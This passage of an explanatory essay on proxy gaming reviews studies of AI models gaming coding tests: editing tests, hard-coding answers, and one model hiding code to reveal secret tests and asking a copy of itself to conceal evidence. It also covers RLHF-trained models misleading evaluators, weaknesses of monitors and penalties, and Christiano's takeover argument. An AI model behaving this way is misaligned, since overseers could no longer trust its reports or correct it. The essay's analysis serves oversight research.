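Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present one. *Actual Balance*, a stricter condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves the world worse than it started. The world that starts with 3 of each meets both conditions, but the one that starts with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance.

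Actual Balance seems plausible for web search. If a web with no accurate pages would be worse than today's, however readable it was, then perfectly optimising a ranking that ignored accuracy would be a disaster. However, the theorems concern only the final result and do not predict how soon it arrives. The plumbers and spammers in earlier sections never had the power to reallocate everything, which is partly why the omitted qualities survived.

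Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can avoid the bad outcome by repeatedly changing which attributes the score covers while keeping the others fixed. Neth objects that the designer would then have to measure every attribute at some point and know how much each one matters, and that a proxy was needed because the designer couldn't do this. A more modest method is to stop whenever things get worse and then build a better proxy. This requires only that the designer can reliably tell whether things are improving.

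### Measuring reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is when an AI system gets a high training or test score in a way its designers did not intend. Software tests are convenient for studying it because they check programs automatically. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by cheating.

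OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test result had been changed, and 54% of those with an added test that contradicted an existing one. On LiveCodeBench, a set of simpler problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result. Some models edited the tests even though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, returned different answers on different calls, or redefined when two values counted as equal.

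The rates depended on the instructions. On contradictory tasks from LiveCodeBench, stricter wording cut cheating from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The loosest instructions were to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating under them may have been an attempt to obey conflicting orders. The strictest were to stop and report any faulty test. The SWE-bench figures come from strict instructions, so they are harder to attribute to conflicting orders.

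Changing what a model is able to do also affects how often it cheats. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

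### Do more capable models cheat more?

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the altered SWE-bench tasks, although the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining tables in a database. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions required. Almost all the agents did nearly perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test results was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared.

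Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because an honest but weak programmer could also write features that work separately and fail together. Some cases were clearly cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had hard-coded the test inputs, but the average gap reflects both cheating and incompetence.

Both trends could hold at once. Suppose, for example, that models try to solve each task honestly and game some of the tasks they cannot solve. More capable models would then solve more tasks, but would also be better at gaming the rest.

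| Model | Tasks solved honestly | Share of the rest gamed | Ordinary tasks gamed | Impossible tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Middling | 80% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 90% |

As models get stronger, gaming keeps rising on impossible tasks, but on ordinary tasks it rises and then falls, because the strongest model can usually solve them without it. Less gaming on familiar work is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on tasks that are too hard for it.

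Developers also give stronger models harder work. In SpecBench, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

### What training does

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model with additional reinforcement learning, and found much more reward hacking in R1-Zero. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned small models on synthetic examples, then applied reinforcement learning in a setting where the models could cheat. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of hacking on a separate coding test rose from 4% before both stages to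 41% after them. Most of Qwen3-8B's hacking appeared during reinforcement learning, which raised its rate from 3% to 17%.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared two kinds on two models already trained to follow different sorts of rules. One kind rewarded hacking, and the other used coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat on.

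After ordinary training, both models hacked less than before on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks. On its LiveCodeBench tasks, their rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded hacking, although the second model's rate on these tasks also rose during ordinary training. These results suggest that hacking depends more on what the training rewards than on reinforcement learning itself. A developer might avoid most of the problem by removing every flaw from the training tasks, but the audits of SWE-bench show how hard it is to find them all.

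### When cheating spoils the measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

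METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not regard any of the three results as robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

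All of these rates count only detected cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to review records of known cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. If a model's true cheating rate stayed at 50% while detection fell from 80% to 40%, its measured rate would fall from 40% to 20%.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed anything worse. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR had seen it reason about the evaluation environment.

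## When the exploiter is far more capable than the designer

Designers limit gaming by making it difficult, hiding or updating the rule, detecting fakes and punishing cheats. If all that fails, they ask a person to check. Each method relies on a limit on what the exploiter knows or can do. An AI system much more capable than the people overseeing it might not have those limits.

### When manipulation becomes cheap

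In the cut-off example, 1,000 people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 400 with at least 0.6 are qualified, and acceptance is worth 1 to each person. If raising a score by one unit costs c, people will raise theirs by up to 1/c, so the designer needs a cut-off of 0.6 + 1/c to accept only the qualified. That is 0.8 when c is 5, but 1.6 when c is 1, which is impossible because nobody can score more than 1.

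| Cost per unit | How far people raise their scores | Cut-off needed | Fewest mistakes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 400 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 400 |

At a cost of 1, every cut-off on the scale admits all 1,000 people, including 600 who are unqualified. The designer would make fewer errors by ignoring the score and rejecting everyone, since only the 400 qualified people would be misjudged. Extending the scale to 1.6 would restore perfect accuracy, but qualified people would then spend an average of 0.8 each to get something worth 1.

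Language models have already made it easy to produce a signal that employers relied on. On Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs such as web design, applicants send a written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that employers used to pay more for workers whose proposals were tailored to the job. A one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After language models came into wide use, employers valued tailoring much less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

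Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without this signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to employers and workers fell by only 1%. Employers lost nothing overall because wages fell too, and most of the harm was to able workers.

Employers adapted quickly. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after April 2023, when it introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%, and the decline began within a month. Tailoring lost value even in proposals written without the tool, since employers could not tell which proposals had used it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared, so the tool may not explain the whole decline.

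Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs and are harder to fake. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get work. Still, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs.

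Making a signal easier to manipulate does not always ruin it. Bo Cowgill, discussing his research in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, says that in some conditions AI reveals skill more clearly. That could happen if able people got more out of the tool than others. But on Freelancer.com, the workers whose tailoring improved most were those who had tailored their proposals least before.

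A very capable exploiter could also defeat the employers' fallback of relying on a good record. Requiring a good record deters exploiters because building one takes real work. A system that can do that work easily could build a good record and exploit the trust later.

### Secrecy and updates

Outsiders can work out a secret rule from its decisions. If the rule is a single cut-off between 0 and 1, an exploiter who can submit test cases can halve the possible range with each one. Seven tests locate the cut-off to within 0.01, and 20 to within a millionth. Real ranking rules are far more complicated, but exploiters don't need to reconstruct them fully, as the repeated attempts in *GEO-BENCH* showed. A designer can limit the number of tests per account, but this fails if the exploiter can open many accounts or practise on a similar system.

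Random checks hold up better because even the most skilled exploiter can't predict a fair draw. Suppose people review a random 5% of an AI system's work and always recognise any cheating in it. If the system cheats on 100 tasks, they have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. If it cheats only once, the chance is 5%.

Updating a rule works only while exploiters find new tricks slowly. Suppose a search engine takes ten days to fix a trick and spammers find a new one every 100 days. Spammers then have a working trick 10% of the time. If a more capable spammer finds one every ten days, they always have a working trick, even though the engine fixes each one as quickly as before.

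Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy for exploiters who plan ahead is to wait before using new data, but this also weakens when the exploiter is very patient. By their formula, the 44-round delay in the earlier example grows to about 9,200 rounds if the exploiter values each round's income at 99.9% of the previous round's. An AI system that expects to run for years might be that patient.

### Detection and penalties

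A detector can't tell fakes from honest work if the exploiter can match honest work on every feature the detector uses. It will flag both equally often, and stricter settings will produce more false alarms. Designers can look instead for traces that the exploiter does not control. For example, the sellers of fake Amazon reviews could disguise a review, but PayPal still had a record of the refund.

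Recruiters seem to value writing more if they believe a person wrote it. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed greater value on high-quality human-written letters. This preference gives applicants a reason to make AI-written letters look human, so it helps recruiters only if they can tell which letters people wrote.

Penalties deter less as cheating becomes harder to detect. To deter someone who would gain $500 by cheating, the penalty must exceed $2,500 if the chance of detection is 20%, and $50,000 if it is 1%. Some exploiters cannot pay large penalties, as the TruHeight case showed.

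In AI training, a penalty for cheating can also make cheating harder to detect. Suppose a model gains 10 points by cheating on a task and loses 20 if it is caught. If overseers detect 60% of obvious cheating and 10% of subtle cheating, the model loses 2 points on average when it cheats obviously and gains 8 when it cheats subtly. Training then discourages obvious cheating and encourages subtle cheating. This penalty would discourage both only if overseers caught more than half of the subtle cheating.

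### Can people still judge the result?

A person who makes the final decision is a useful safeguard only if the exploiter cannot easily mislead them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems change people's minds. Participants in online surveys rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system arguing for the proposal.

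The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, which included seeing what the AI would have said in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

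The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

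These effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a persuader may need to influence only one decision. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

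However, the participants were giving opinions on political questions, not acting as reviewers, and were not rewarded for being right. A reviewer with enough time and a question that has a correct answer should be harder to mislead. Limiting the length of an AI system's explanations might also help, but the AI was still as persuasive as the best debaters under such a limit, and a model trained to persuade in few words might be even more persuasive.

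In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who were trying to find errors. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the help of a model's argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program worked, and they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

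| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. In the second version of the reading task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with 50% for random guessing.

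The students' tests were in effect a hidden rule, because the model had no access to them. Its training score came from the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. After training, some of its wrong programs still passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. Its programs also became harder to read, which made the students more dependent on testing.

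Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors with a *probe*, a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A similar probe had scored 99.3% (guessing would score 50%) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. A designer who tests a detector only on deliberately produced cheating may therefore overestimate how well it will work.

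The experiment used small models and gave evaluators little time. For the reading task, the correct answers came from people with no time limit, so more time might have prevented many of the mistakes. Models trained on correctness instead of predicted approval misled evaluators far less. Hurried reviewers became less reliable when judging a model trained on what such reviewers tend to approve. Neither study tested a highly capable model against experts with ample time and good tools.

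### The argument that repairs will stop working

In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that people will be able to repair bad proxies only "for a while". Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, but trial and error needs a result that someone can measure quickly. It can find ways to persuade voters, but not to help them decide what would be good for society. A police force that optimises for fewer complaints might eventually suppress them.

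At first, people notice such failures and fix the proxy. Christiano expects that as the systems grow more complex, the fixing will become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people will automate that too. The automated repairs then need their own measure of success, which exploiters can also game.

The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would perform well in training because that brings it more influence. Choosing the systems that seem most trustworthy therefore rewards any system that can appear trustworthy, whether or not it is. Christiano argues that any attempt to suppress these systems depends on people knowing or understanding something that the systems do not. If people fix every small failure promptly, they may get no larger warning before many systems fail together.

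Manheim and Garrabrant argue more generally that Goodhart's law matters more as more optimising power goes into the proxy, which they say makes it especially critical for AI. But Kwa and colleagues proved that more optimisation keeps helping if the proxy's errors are independent of the goal and have light tails.

Christiano describes what he expects if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend. He says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He explains how repair could fail but does not show how likely that is.

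### What designers could still do

Designers will have capable AI too, and could use it to check pages, reviews or other AI systems. Whether they can keep up with exploiters depends on how much AI lowers the cost of checking relative to the cost of exploiting. Suppose a spammer with $10,000 pays $10 to write each page, and a search engine pays $1 to check each one. The spammer produces 1,000 pages and the engine spends $1,000 checking them. If AI makes writing 1,000 times cheaper and checking 100 times cheaper, the spammer can produce a million pages with the same budget, and the engine has to spend $10,000 to check them.

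The designer also has to trust the AI that does the checking. If its training rewarded conclusions that people found convincing, the AI may have the weakness that Wen and colleagues measured.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can confirm the answer. Some failures are also obvious. The mathematician George Dantzig once used his method for solving optimisation problems to plan his own diet, and the resulting plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He ruled out vinegar, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The plans did him no harm because he could see that they were absurd before following them.

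A capable exploiter would avoid obvious mistakes, and many goals can't be checked quickly. To find out whether a page recommends the best laptop, someone has to test the laptops. Designers could limit powerful systems to work they can check thoroughly, but that would exclude many of the tasks they needed a proxy for.

The designer can refuse access or payment without judging each piece of work. A bank, for example, can close an account without knowing which of the account holder's advertisements are false. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even a very persuasive AI system must reach people through platforms that may ask users to prove who they are. But exploiters can use other people's identities, as the review sellers and counterfeiters did. Cutting off an AI system also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it.

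### How far web search is a guide

Search engines have stayed useful through about three decades of spam without eliminating it, which is evidence that repeated, imperfect repairs can be enough. But this evidence comes from a contest with many exploiters who were about as capable as the engineers and seldom did lasting harm.

Having many exploiters helps the designer discover tricks. Suppose 50 spammers know the same trick, and each has a 5% chance of using it in a given week. There is a 92% chance that at least one will reveal it to the search engine that week. A single exploiter can wait for the best moment. A million copies of one AI model might behave more like a single exploiter than like a million spammers, because they were all shaped by the same training.

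Engineers could also understand most tricks once they had seen them. A link farm looks odd to anyone who examines the links. If an exploiter is much more capable than the designer, its methods may stay unclear even to someone with a full record of what it did, and the designer would not know what to fix.

Most search engine failures did little harm. Someone who clicked on a useless page could go back and try another, while the engine collected data for its next update. A search engine that returned only one bad result in a hundred would be excellent. But a system with a 1% chance each month of causing an irreversible disaster would have a 63% chance of causing one within 100 months.

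Spammers also need people to keep using the search engine, so they have some interest in its survival. Christiano expects influence-seeking AI systems to behave well at first for a similar reason, and to stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. If he is right, years of good results would be weak evidence of how the systems would behave after that point.

The table shows which defences still work when the contest differs from search in one of these ways.

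| Defence | One exploiter | Little time to respond | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the rule after a trick appears | Weaker, because no competitor reveals the trick | Fails | Too late |
| Making manipulation expensive | Works if the exploiter really bears the cost | Works if already in place | Works if the cost exceeds the gain |
| Random checks | Work over many attempts | Work only before an action takes effect | Miss most single attempts |
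| Refusing access | Works if the exploiter has no other route | Works if already in place | Works if already in place |

A designer who faces a single exploiter can sometimes benefit from updating the rule quickly, as in Zrnic and colleagues' model. But a far more capable exploiter would probably adapt faster than the designer, who would then need a rule that still works after the exploiter has studied it.

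A designer can require human approval for each irreversible action, or make the system unable to take such actions. Approval is practical only if such actions are rare and the reviewers are hard to mislead. Removing the ability depends less on anyone's judgement, but the designer must know in advance which actions are dangerous and must give up any good they could have done. A company whose competitors accept the risk may be reluctant to give up those benefits.
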